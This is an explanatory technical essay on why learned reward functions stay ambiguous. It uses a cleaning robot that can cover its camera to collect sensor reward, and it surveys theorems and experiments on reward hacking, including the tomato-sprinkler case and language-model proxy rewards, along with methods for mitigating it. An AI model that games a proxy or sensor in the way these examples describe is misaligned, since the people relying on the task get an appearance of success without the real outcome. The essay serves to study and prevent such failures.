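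Raising the reward for one possible next state therefore means lowering it for another, and the reward for the less likely state must change more.

A noisy sensor produces this kind of difference. Suppose the camera reads 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability when the floor is clean, and 0 when it is dirty. We split C into C⁻, where the camera reads 0.8, and C⁺, where it reads 1.2, so that the reading is a function of the state. Once the floor is clean, the room moves to each of these states with probability 0.5 at every step. Attempting to clean from D leads to each with probability 0.2, so the average sensor reward is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.4. The average outcome reward is also 0.4. When the floor is already clean, both averages are 1.

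Potential shaping cannot produce this difference. To match it on the steps where the room stays in C⁻ or stays in C⁺, the potential would have to be 2 in C⁻ and −2 in C⁺. Shaping would then add −3.8 on the move from C⁻ to C⁺, but the sensor reward exceeds the outcome reward by 0.2 on that move.

With the original, noiseless camera, the outcome and sensor rewards differ only on moves into K. Skalse and colleagues describe such a difference as a mask, which lets the reward vary freely on a specified set of transitions. They distinguish impossible transitions, which have probability zero, from unreachable ones, which appear in no run from a starting state. In the training room, moving from D to K is impossible and therefore unreachable. Staying in K is possible but also unreachable, because the robot can't get there. The two rewards therefore differ by a mask of unreachable transitions.

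A mask of impossible transitions is also an S′-redistribution, because the reward on a transition with probability zero doesn't affect the average reward. A mask of unreachable transitions can change that average, so it may not be an S′-redistribution. For example, staying in K has an average reward of 0 under the outcome reward and 1 under the sensor reward.

### What each source of data leaves open

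Skalse and colleagues worked out the ambiguity of a range of data sources. They begin with the Q-function of a policy, which gives the value of every action in every state. Its Bellman equation rearranges to

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average of Q at the next state and action).

Anyone who knows Q can compute the right-hand side, and the averages on the left determine Q. Q therefore determines the average reward for each state-action pair, and so determines the reward function up to S′-redistribution.

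Nobody observes a demonstrator's Q-function directly. We can infer the differences between Q-values within a state from how often the demonstrator takes each action, but adding the same number to all the Q-values of one state doesn't change these frequencies. This extra ambiguity is potential shaping. A soft-optimal policy therefore determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, and so does a Boltzmann-rational policy, another common model of imperfect behaviour. Like a soft-optimal agent, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, but it values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. With the corresponding setting, the cleaning robot would clean about 70 per cent of the time under this model, compared with 77 per cent under the soft-optimal one. Neither figure changes if we replace the outcome reward with the sensor reward.

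For optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues describe the ambiguity with what they call optimality-preserving transformations. Choose any new value Ψ(s) for each state. The new reward must satisfy

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for the rest. The average reward of an optimal action is then Ψ(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′), and that of any other action is lower by an arbitrary amount. The formula for soft-optimal policies has the same structure, except that the frequency of an action fixes its shortfall at −λ log π(a | s). Optimal behaviour reveals only whether the shortfall is zero.

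This result assumes that the observer sees every optimal action, for example because the agent alternates between equally good ones. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere could always explain the behaviour. An observer who makes the assumption when it is false will mistake some optimal actions for suboptimal ones. Skalse and colleagues consider the consequences mild, since every action that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true one.

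People can also judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In a common model, a person compares two runs and usually favours the one with the higher total reward, but makes more mistakes when the totals are close. If p is the probability of favouring one run and β measures the person's reliability, then log(p/(1 − p))/β is the difference in total reward. An empty run has zero reward, so comparing it with a single transition reveals the exact reward of that transition. With β = 1, someone who favours the transition 73 per cent of the time gives it a reward of 1. This result holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

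A person who never makes mistakes provides less information, because error-free comparisons show only the order of the runs. Suppose a task gives a single reward and ends. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 3 or 0 with equal chance. Lowering the 3 to 1.5 changes no comparison between runs, but the risky action's average reward falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so the safe action becomes the better choice. Error-free comparisons of runs can therefore be too ambiguous for finding an optimal policy, even in the environment they came from. Comparisons between lotteries over runs avoid this problem, because they reveal how much better one run is than another.

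The table applies the catalogue to both cameras. "Segments" are pieces of runs that may begin in any state, and "full runs" begin in D. In the noisy camera's column, the person judging knows the reading at each step.

| Data | Differences between rewards left open | Separates outcome from sensor, camera out of reach | Separates outcome from sensor, noisy camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function in every state | S′-redistribution | Yes | No |
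| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | S′-redistribution and shaping | No | No |
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations | No | No |
| Full runs of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent | S′-redistribution, shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions | No | No |
| Comparisons of segments, with mistakes | Mask of impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
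| Comparisons of full runs, with mistakes | Shaping\* and a mask of unreachable transitions | No | Yes |
| Comparisons of segments, error-free | Mask of impossible transitions and positive rescaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons of full runs, error-free | At least shaping\*, positive rescaling and a mask of unreachable transitions | No | Yes |
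| Comparisons of lotteries over full runs | Shaping\*, positive rescaling and a mask of unreachable transitions | No | Yes |

\* With the same potential in every starting state.

Demonstrations can't show whether the reward depends on the noisy camera's readings or on the state of the floor, but judgements of single runs can. If the floor becomes clean at the same moment in two runs, they are equally good under the outcome reward, but the run with more readings of 1.2 is better under the sensor reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence always reduces the ambiguity when each rules out possible rewards that the other doesn't.

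No such combination helps with the unreachable camera if all the runs begin in D, because each run earns the same under both rewards, whether a robot demonstrates it or a person judges it. Only sources that contain information about K separate the rewards. One example is a person's verdict on a segment that begins with the camera already covered.

### Why the ambiguity is benign in the training environment

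Skalse and Abate show that data from soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents are enough to recover the true ranking of all policies in the environment where the data were collected. Data from optimal agents recover the optimal policies but usually not the ranking. An observer who sees an agent always choose the best of three actions, for example, doesn't learn which of the other two is worse. Either kind of data is enough to find an optimal policy for that environment.

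If the data show all the optimal actions in the training room, any remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless for choosing an optimal policy in that room. This is true almost by definition, because the data would distinguish any two rewards that led to different optimal policies there.

For the outcome and sensor rewards, one can also say which feature of the dynamics is responsible. Every policy has the same value from D under both rewards if

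Σ τ(s′ | s, a) [R_sensor(s, a, s′) − R_outcome(s, a, s′)] = 0

for every action in every state the robot can reach. With the camera out of reach, each transition on which the rewards differ has probability zero in those states. With the noisy camera, the errors of +0.2 and −0.2 have equal probabilities after every action, so they cancel.

The ambiguity can be benign even if the camera is inaccurate. Readings that were 0.1 too high in every state would add a constant to the reward, and readings that were 10 per cent too high would rescale it. Neither error would change the optimal policies. But the two rewards can favour different actions if the robot's actions affect the average error. Suppose the robot had a third action, "polish the lens", which kept a clean floor clean but made the noisy camera read 1.2 every time. Polishing would be the only optimal action on a clean floor under the sensor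 reward, while all three actions would be equally good under the outcome reward. An observer who saw how the robot behaved on clean floors could then tell the two rewards apart.

The condition contains the training probabilities τ, so it applies only while those probabilities stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward with the correct averages under one set of dynamics can have any averages wherever the new dynamics differ.

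## What happens to the ambiguity when the dynamics change?

The camera in the training room hung out of reach. Suppose someone moves it to a low shelf, so that "cover" always takes the room from D to K, and nothing else changes.

Under the outcome reward, always cleaning is still worth 8.70, and covering the camera is worth 0 because the floor stays dirty forever. Under the sensor reward, covering the camera earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10. The robot could also try to clean once and cover the camera if that fails. Under the sensor reward this is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.4, because a failed attempt delays the first clean picture by one step.

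| Value from D, camera within reach | Outcome reward | Sensor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 8.70 | 8.70 |
| Clean once, then cover if the floor is still dirty | 4 | 9.4 |
| Cover at once | 0 | 10 |

The two columns put the policies in opposite orders, and the same would happen with any other list of policies. A first attempt at cleaning adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the outcome value. It takes 0.6 from the sensor value, because it fails with probability 0.6 and a failure costs one step of clean pictures. For later attempts both amounts shrink by the same factor, so for every policy

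sensor value = 10 − 0.15 × outcome value.

In training, the outcome reward and the sensor reward gave every policy the same value. After the dynamics change, they rank policies in opposite order. A robot that optimises the sensor reward covers the camera, and its regret under the outcome reward is 8.70, the maximum possible.

A robot that copied the demonstrator's policy would still clean when it saw a dirty floor, and would lose nothing under the new dynamics, but optimizing one of the rewards that explain this policy would lead to the worst possible result. This example goes against the usual argument for IRL, which is that a reward transfers better than a policy.

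### When covering only sometimes works

Suppose the shelf is awkward to reach, so that "cover" succeeds with probability e and otherwise leaves the room in D. Under the sensor reward, C and K are equally good, so the robot picks whichever action is more likely to get it out of D. It cleans if e is below 0.4 and covers the camera if e is above 0.4. Its regret under the outcome reward is 0 when it cleans and 8.70 when it covers the camera.

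A designer who tested the robot in a room where covering works 39 per cent of the time would therefore see the same behaviour as in the training room, and could not tell from the test what the robot would do at 41 per cent.

A soft-optimal robot changes its behaviour more gradually. With λ = 1 and the sensor reward, it cleans about 77 per cent of the time when covering the camera never works, 50 per cent when e is 0.4 and 32 per cent when covering always works. With the outcome reward, it would cover the camera less than once in 2,000 choices even when covering always works. Randomness in a robot's behaviour can give testers some warning if the tests include rooms where covering sometimes works.

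### A shaped reward in the same room

Potential shaping can produce a reward that looks far more dangerous than the sensor reward. If we shape the outcome reward with a potential of 20 in K and 0 in every other state, the robot receives 0.9 × 20 = 18 when it covers the camera, whereas the sensor reward gives only 1. But for every later step in K it receives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. Discounted to the moment of covering, these later rewards total −2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −18, which cancels the initial 18. Covering is still worth 0 and cleaning is still worth 8.70, so the robot cleans.

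This holds for every value of e, because either both the gain and the later losses occur or neither does. An observer of the training room can rule out neither this reward nor the sensor reward. Mistaking this reward for the outcome reward does no harm on the low shelf, although an agent with a different discount could still go wrong. The sensor reward has no later losses to offset its gains.

### Any change in the dynamics is enough

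In the camera example, the robot reaches a state that it could never reach in training, so data from the old room provide little information about that state. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states differ greatly between the two environments, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference among rewards that fit the data equally well. A method that gives a reward of 0 to every move absent from its training data would return the outcome reward here, and the robot would behave well.

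Their theorem on transfer covers much smaller differences. Let τ₁ be the training dynamics, τ₂ the new dynamics and R₁ the true reward. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then some reward R₂ has the same averages as R₁ under τ₁, and has the average L(s, a) under τ₂ wherever the two dynamics differ:

Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) for every s and a, and

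For every state s and action a where the transition dynamics τ₁(· | s, a) and τ₂(· | s, a) differ, the expected value of the reward R₂ under τ₂ equals L(s, a):

Σ τ₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a).

For each state and action, the proof uses two linear equations whose unknowns are the rewards for the possible next states. Two such equations can conflict only if the coefficients of one are a multiple of the coefficients of the other. The coefficients here are probabilities that add up to 1 in each equation, so the only possible multiple is 1, which would make the two distributions the same. Since they differ, the equations have a solution.

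For "cover" in D, the unknowns are the reward x for staying in D and the reward y for moving to K. In training the room always stays in D, so the first equation gives x = 0. In the new room the second equation is (1 − e)x + ey = L, so y = L/e. For example, if covering moves the room to K once in a hundred attempts, a reward of 100 for that move gives "cover" an average reward of 1 per attempt.

This also explains why the size of the change doesn't matter. Let W be the value of entering K under some candidate reward that agrees with the outcome reward elsewhere. The robot prefers covering to cleaning when

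eW + (1 − e) × 0.9 × 8.70 > 8.70, or W > 7.83 + 0.87/e.

Under the sensor reward, W is 10, which gives the threshold of 0.4. If e is 0.01, W has to exceed about 95, and if e is 0.001, it has to exceed about 877. The smaller the change in the dynamics, the larger the reward needed to reverse the robot's behaviour. The training data put no limit on that reward, so some candidate reward is always large enough. A camera whose reading never exceeds 1 can't make W larger than 10. A designer who knew that the true reward was such a reading could therefore rule out a reversal for any e below 0.4, but the theorem doesn't assume that the designer knows this.

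The same trade-off holds in general. To shift an action's average reward by c, a candidate must differ from the true reward on some move by at least c divided by the total change in that action's probabilities. The required difference grows without limit as the two dynamics approach each other, but it stays finite unless they are identical.

Skalse and Abate show that if a data source can't detect S′-redistribution under the training dynamics, it can't guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under any other dynamics, even if the two differ in only a single state. The result covers optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, and anything else that can be computed from Q-values. It matters for the common practice of learning in simulation and then moving to the real world, an example Skalse and colleagues give, because no simulation matches its target exactly.

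This theorem does not apply to people's comparisons of run segments, because those comparisons leave only the rewards of impossible moves undetermined. The move from D to K was impossible in the training room, so comparisons could show that staying in K is worth nothing without ruling out a bonus of 100 for moving from D to K.

By contrast, changing only where the agent starts is harmless. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that, assuming the agent can reach every state, two rewards with the same optimal actions in every state will still share those actions wherever a run begins.

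### Two rewards on a slippery floor

A grid example from Skalse and Abate shows the effect without any newly reachable states. The edges of the grid wrap around, so an agent that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. Its four actions are up, down, left and right. In training the floor is slippery, so "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right, each with probability one third, and the other actions slip sideways in the same way. In the new environment the floor is dry and every action moves the agent straight.

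The two rewards depend only on the direction of each move:

| Direction of the move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right | 1 | 3 |
| Down-right | 1 | 1 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left | −1 | −3 |
| Down-left | −1 | −1 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 3 + 1)/3 = 1 under the second. "Left" earns −1 on average under both, and "up" and "down" earn 0. The rewards differ by S′-redistribution, so we can't tell them apart from any record of an agent's behaviour.

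On the dry floor, "right" earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and "left" does the opposite. An agent with the second reward therefore always goes left. With a discount of 0.9, this is worth −10 under the first reward, while always going right is worth 10. The regret is 20, the largest possible. Yet the agent had already made every one of these moves in training, when slipping took it in all eight directions.

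Drying the floor completely is a large change, and this pair of rewards would still produce the same behavior after a smaller one. Suppose the agent goes straight with probability q and slips to each side with probability (1 − q)/2. The average for "right" under the second reward is then 2 − 3q, which stays positive until q reaches two thirds. With other candidates, a much smaller change is enough to alter the behavior. If we multiply every difference between the two rewards by 100, a move to the right earns −199, a move up-right earns 201 and a move down-right still earns 1. On the training floor the average for "right" is still 1. But if a barely noticeable improvement in grip raises q from 0.333 to 0.34, the average for "right" drops to −1 and the average for "left" rises from −1 to 1, so the agent goes left instead.

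### How far apart the remaining rewards can be

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that data of this kind can't guarantee exactly the right optimal policies once the dynamics change. They presumed that the learned reward would lead to similar policies if the old and new dynamics were nearly the same, but left the analysis to later work. In their 2024 paper, they did that analysis and found no such guarantee.

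Skalse and Abate measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call a STARC metric. The metric removes from each reward everything that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can change, scales what is left to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two results. At a distance of 0, the rewards rank all policies the same way, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret from optimising one reward instead of the other.

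The theorem is that, for any true reward, there are pairs of rewards that both fit the training data but whose distance from each other under the new dynamics is arbitrarily close to 1. At least one reward in such a pair must be roughly 1/2 or more away from the true reward.

The proof starts from a reward R† that averages 0 for every action under the training dynamics but affects the ranking of policies under the new dynamics. In the camera example, R† could be 1 for moving from D to K and 0 otherwise. Adding any multiple of R† to the true reward R leaves the training data unchanged, so every reward R + αR† is a candidate. When α is a very large positive number, R hardly matters, and the ranking depends almost entirely on how soon and how often a policy covers the camera, while a very large negative α nearly reverses that ranking. When these two rewards are scaled to length 1, they point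 in almost opposite directions.

This worst-case result shows that badly wrong rewards can fit the data perfectly. A learning method would not necessarily choose one of them, and a method that preferred small rewards would avoid the most extreme cases. But the sensor reward is not an extreme case. Its values are all 0 or 1, and it is no larger on any move than the outcome reward is on a clean floor.

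The same mathematics applies when an observer is wrong about the demonstrator's environment. Skalse and Abate show that an observer must know the dynamics exactly to be sure of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies. Suppose the camera is already on the low shelf and a robot with the sensor reward always covers it, but the observer believes the camera is still out of reach. The observer then thinks the robot keeps choosing an action that does nothing over one that might clean the floor. Unless the robot is indifferent, the observer must conclude that it prefers a dirty floor. A second robot given this inferred reward would avoid cleaning, although the first robot did not prefer dirty floors.

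### Rewards stored by state and action

Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem on transfer relies on rewards that depend on the next state. S′-redistribution moves reward between possible next states, so it can't change a reward that depends only on the state and action. The theorem and its consequences don't apply to rewards of this form, so using them might seem to make the ambiguity safer.

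But in this form the shaping term itself contains the dynamics, because it uses the average potential of the next state:

γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Skalse and Abate note that, among these rewards, S′-redistribution alone is impossible and ordinary shaping requires the same potential in every state, but combining the two still allows any potential. One first adds an ordinary shaping term, then uses S′-redistribution to replace that term with its average over the next states. Ordinary shaping is harmless under all dynamics, but the redistribution is harmless only under the dynamics used to compute the average, so the same is true of the combined term.

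Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this geometrically. For rewards on states and actions, the shaping terms form a linear space, im(E − γP), with one dimension per state. Here P represents the dynamics, and E copies each state's potential to all its actions. The space is orthogonal to the set of visit frequencies that policies can achieve, so adding a shaping term to the reward never changes the difference in value between two policies. Changing the dynamics generally changes this space.

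In the camera example, averaging over the training dynamics gives an outcome reward of 0.4 for cleaning in D, 0 for covering in D, 1 for either action in C and 0 for either action in K. The sensor reward has the same numbers except that it gives 1 for either action in K. With a potential of −10 in K and 0 elsewhere, shaping now accounts for the whole difference:

| State and action | Sensor reward minus outcome reward | Shaping term, training dynamics | Shaping term, new dynamics |
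|---|---|---|---|
| D, "clean" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, "cover" | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| C, either action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K, either action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this form, the sensor reward is a shaped version of the outcome reward. It wasn't when rewards were defined on whole transitions, because the move from D to K didn't fit. Averaging over the training dynamics gives that move a weight of zero, so the table no longer shows the mismatch, even though it still exists.

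Now put the stored numbers into a robot in the room with the low shelf. Covering earns 0 at once and then 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cleaning once, and covering if that fails, is worth

0.4 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9) = 8.86.

The robot covers the camera, and its regret under the outcome reward is still 8.70. Its preference for covering is weaker than with the reward on whole transitions, where the values were 10 and 9.4, because it now gets no reward for the step in which it covers the camera. If covering works only with probability e, the robot covers the camera when e is above about 0.74, up from 0.4. Shaping computed for the new room would have prevented this by subtracting 9 from the reward for covering, but the stored reward contains the shaping term from the old room.

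The contrast between the sensor reward and a shaped reward therefore holds only for rewards on whole transitions. An observer who stores rewards by state and action can know the demonstrator's reward up to shaping and still build a robot that covers the camera. Whether a shaping term does harm depends on its potentials. With a potential of 20 in K, the stored version gives −2 for every step there but omits the gain of 18 on entry, so the robot has another reason to avoid K. With a potential of −1,000, it gives 100 for every step in K, and the robot covers the camera even if an attempt succeeds only once in 1,000 times. A term stays a shaping term in both rooms only if D and K have the same potential, since it then doesn't matter which of them "cover" leads to.

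Rewards on states and actions can do better than this when the change in dynamics is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee for this case under conditions that include a bounded set of candidate rewards.

Leaving out the next state also causes a problem when the observer finds exactly the right numbers. Skalse and colleagues point out that it assumes the true reward doesn't depend on where an action leads. The outcome reward does, because the robot receives it for a clean floor and not for the attempt. If the robot's brush breaks and "clean" never works again, the stored version still gives 0.4 for every attempt, so endless scrubbing has a value of 4 under that version and 0 under the outcome reward on whole transitions.

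## Can the ambiguity do harm without any change in the dynamics?

In the low-shelf example, someone moved the camera after training. Suppose instead that the camera sat on the low shelf from the start, so "cover" always worked, but every run on record shows the robot cleaning. The record looks the same as one from the room where the camera is out of reach. What the observer can conclude depends on why no recorded run shows the robot covering the camera.

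| Why the record shows no covering | Does the sensor reward fit the record? | What a robot with the sensor reward does in the same room |
|---|---|---|
| Covering was impossible | Yes | Cleans |
| An optimal agent knew that it could cover, and cleaned | No | Covers |
| Nobody who supplied the runs tried it | Yes | Covers |

When covering is impossible, the two rewards give every policy the same value from D, so optimising either one does no harm until the room changes.

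### When the demonstrator could have covered the camera

With the camera on the low shelf, an optimal agent with the sensor reward would have covered it at once, because covering is worth 10 and cleaning only 8.70. If an optimal agent knew this and still cleaned, it did not have the sensor reward.

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues describes which rewards such demonstrations cannot rule out. The observer sees unlimited runs of an optimal agent that takes each of its optimal actions at least sometimes. The agent may never visit some states it could reach, such as K here. A candidate reward fits the runs if it meets a looser version of the condition for optimal policies. Each state s has a value Ψ(s), and no action's average reward plus discounted next value may exceed it. In the states the agent visits, the actions that reach Ψ(s) must be exactly those that were optimal for the agent. In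 the other states, at least one action must reach Ψ(s), but it can be any action.

The runs therefore give no information about which action is best in K. But the limit also applies to covering in D, which leads to K. Under the sensor reward, Ψ(D) is 8.70 and Ψ(K) is 10, so covering comes to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. This exceeds 8.70, so the sensor reward doesn't fit.

A modified sensor reward does fit the runs. Suppose the robot loses 1 when it covers the camera and still receives 1 for each later step in K. Covering is then worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the robot cleans. Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to "compensate" in this way for the value of the states beyond. Every reward that fits the runs makes cleaning optimal from D in this room, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless there, but it can still do harm if the dynamics change. If the brush wears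 down until cleaning works only one time in ten, always cleaning is worth 5.26, less than the 8 for covering, and a robot with the modified reward covers the camera.

This inference requires that covering was the better choice under the sensor reward and that the demonstrator knew it. If covering worked less than 40 per cent of the time, an agent with the sensor reward would have cleaned too. An agent that had never noticed the low shelf would have cleaned under either reward. An observer who wrongly assumed the agent had noticed the shelf would rule out the sensor reward even if that was the agent's true reward.

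### When the data never include covering

Now suppose that people score or compare runs, all from a robot that only ever cleans. Their judgements can't separate the outcome reward from the sensor reward, but the two rewards have different optimal policies in this room even with the dynamics unchanged. A robot that optimises the sensor reward covers the camera and loses 8.70 as measured by the outcome reward.

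The catalogue of data sources doesn't rule this out, because its results for scores and comparisons assume that people judge every possible run. A single judged run with a covered camera would be enough to tell the two rewards apart, since it is worth 0 under one and 10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues leave restricted sets of runs to later work.

In this case the change comes from the policy. Let μ_π(s, a) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. If R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one, both averaged over next states, then R̂ misjudges the value of π by

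Σ μ_π(s, a) [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

A test on the training data weights the same errors by how often each state and action occurs in the data. Optimising a policy for the highest learned reward then favours states and actions where R̂ is too high. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a policy-induced distribution shift.

This also happens in experiments. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward functions trained on 52,326 comparisons in simulated tasks where the relevant features were fully visible. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons about as well as the training ones, but policies optimised on them scored very badly on the true reward. In one task, the learned reward was higher for a robot arm that folded itself up than for one that reached its target. Yet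 in comparisons between such different behaviours, the same reward ranked the better one higher 96.6 per cent of the time.

### Low error and high regret

A little data on covering may not solve the problem. Suppose the robot that supplied the runs covered the camera once in every hundred choices in D. Covering and its aftermath then make up about 2.1 per cent of the discounted time in the data. The sensor reward is wrong by 1 there and correct everywhere else, so its average error is about 0.021. Its regret is still 8.70, the maximum. If the robot covered once in a thousand choices, the error would be about 0.002 and the regret would be the same.

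In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch and prove that it is general. Any bad policy whose states and actions make up less than a share ε of the data can be made optimal by raising the reward for exactly those states and actions to the highest reward available anywhere. The policy then earns the maximum at every step, yet the new reward's average error is less than ε times the range of the true reward. In the camera room, this construction yields the sensor reward, which is 1 for covering the camera and for every step afterwards.

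They also prove that a low enough error does guarantee low regret, provided the data include every action in every state. If each state-action pair makes up at least a share m of the data, an average error of ε means that the error on any one pair is at most ε/m. A robot that optimises the learned reward then loses at most 2ε/(m(1 − γ)). With one covering in a hundred choices, the rarest pair makes up about 0.2 per cent of the data, so to guarantee a loss below 1 the average error would have to be below about 0.0001, and the sensor reward's error is 200 times larger than that.

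Fluri and colleagues show that the mismatch can remain even when the robot is penalised for departing from a known policy, which is a common precaution. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a simple reason for language models. If the learned reward for a response outside the data can grow without limit, it can outweigh any fixed penalty. The paper calls an unbounded reward unrealistic, since developers usually clip or normalise rewards, and obtains a guarantee by assuming that the reward is bounded.

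### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a designer who has some ordinary behaviour in mind, the base policy, and picks a proxy that rises and falls with the true reward during that behaviour. Formally, the proxy R̃ has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward R over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

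If the base policy never covers the camera, the sensor reward has a correlation of exactly 1 with the outcome reward, yet optimising the sensor reward still leads to the worst outcome. If the base policy covers it once in a hundred choices, the correlation is 0.85. The paper also shows that if the mean squared error of a learned reward in training is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

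The main theorem bounds the damage. Let J be the average discounted reward per step, which is the value times 1 − γ. Let π₀ be the base policy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of R and R̃ under it. For every policy π that uses only states and actions that π₀ also uses,

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)]/σ ≥ (1/r) · ([J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)]/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

χ² measures how far π departs from the base policy π₀. It is the average of μ_π/μ_π₀, weighted by the time π spends in each state and action, minus 1. The bound suggests optimising the proxy minus a penalty of σ̃√(1 − r²) · √χ².

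If the base policy chooses covering once in a hundred choices, its value is 8.51 under the outcome reward and 8.72 under the sensor reward. Switching to always covering would raise the sensor value by 1.28 but incur a penalty of about 8.7. Never covering would slightly lower the sensor value and also incur a penalty. The robot therefore keeps the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that, although the penalty prevents reward hacking, they can't guarantee that it leaves room for improvement.

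They tested the method in five environments. In one, a robot should water the tomatoes in a garden but can instead stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The proxy counts tomatoes that look watered, so the garden poses the same problem as the covered camera. For the base policy, they trained a robot on the true reward and made it act at random 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength for each environment.

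| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimised without a penalty | Proxy optimised with the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In the language-model test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a small one for the proxy. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty produced a policy that did worse than the base policy.

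The penalty has to compare how much time policies spend in each state. Developers of language models usually compare only the probabilities of actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in general no penalty of that kind can guarantee an improvement. A small change in the probability of an action can have lasting effects. If the cleaning robot covers the camera in 5 per cent of its choices instead of 1 per cent, the share of discounted time it spends covering the camera or with the camera already covered rises from about 2 to 10 per cent. The two comparisons are equivalent in the usual set-up for language models, because the episode ends after one response.

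### Answers from 2025 and 2026

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. When a cleaning robot switches from the base policy to always covering, the maximum loss in true reward is 9.78 under the earlier bound and 8.51 under the new one. The robot loses exactly 8.51 under the outcome reward, so no reward with the same correlation, mean and variance makes covering worse.

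In the same five kinds of environment, their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier method. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their method using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Neither bound covers a policy that does something the base policy never does. Correlation doesn't constrain the reward for such behavior, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Policies trained with the earlier method still sometimes behaved this way, because the network that estimated how far they departed from the base policy had too little training.

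A robot can respond to this lack of information by being pessimistic. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts a greedy policy, which maximises the best-fitting reward, with a pessimistic one, which maximises the lowest reward among the candidates that the data leave plausible. In the camera room, cleaning is worth 8.70 under both candidates, while covering is worth 10 under one and 0 under the other, so a pessimistic robot cleans. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for a method of this type. The guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, but the true reward must be bounded and among the candidates. However, a pessimistic robot also avoids good options that nobody has tried.

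*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that collects the missing data instead. The method trains a policy on the proxy, has people compare its runs with those of a reference policy, corrects the reward and repeats. When the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, the method gives priority to lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. In the camera room, the first trained robot would cover the camera, people would prefer runs in which the robot cleaned, and the correction would lower the reward for covering the camera.

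They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare, without error, every pair of runs the two policies can produce, and that they judge a run by how far its choices fall short of optimal. In experiments on four environments, including the tomato garden, the method matched or beat every alternative. A program simulated the judge by generating comparisons from the true reward, so no comparison was based on a mistake about which tomatoes were wet.

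### What remains of the claim about new dynamics

For S′-redistribution, and so for the noisy camera, the ambiguity between outcomes and sensor readings matters only when the dynamics change, because no amount of optimisation can expose the difference while the dynamics stay fixed.

For the covered camera, the claim is true only if the robot can't reach K, or if the data would have shown that K is worth reaching. Otherwise, a new policy can do the same harm as a new room, because both change how much time the robot spends in states missing from the data.

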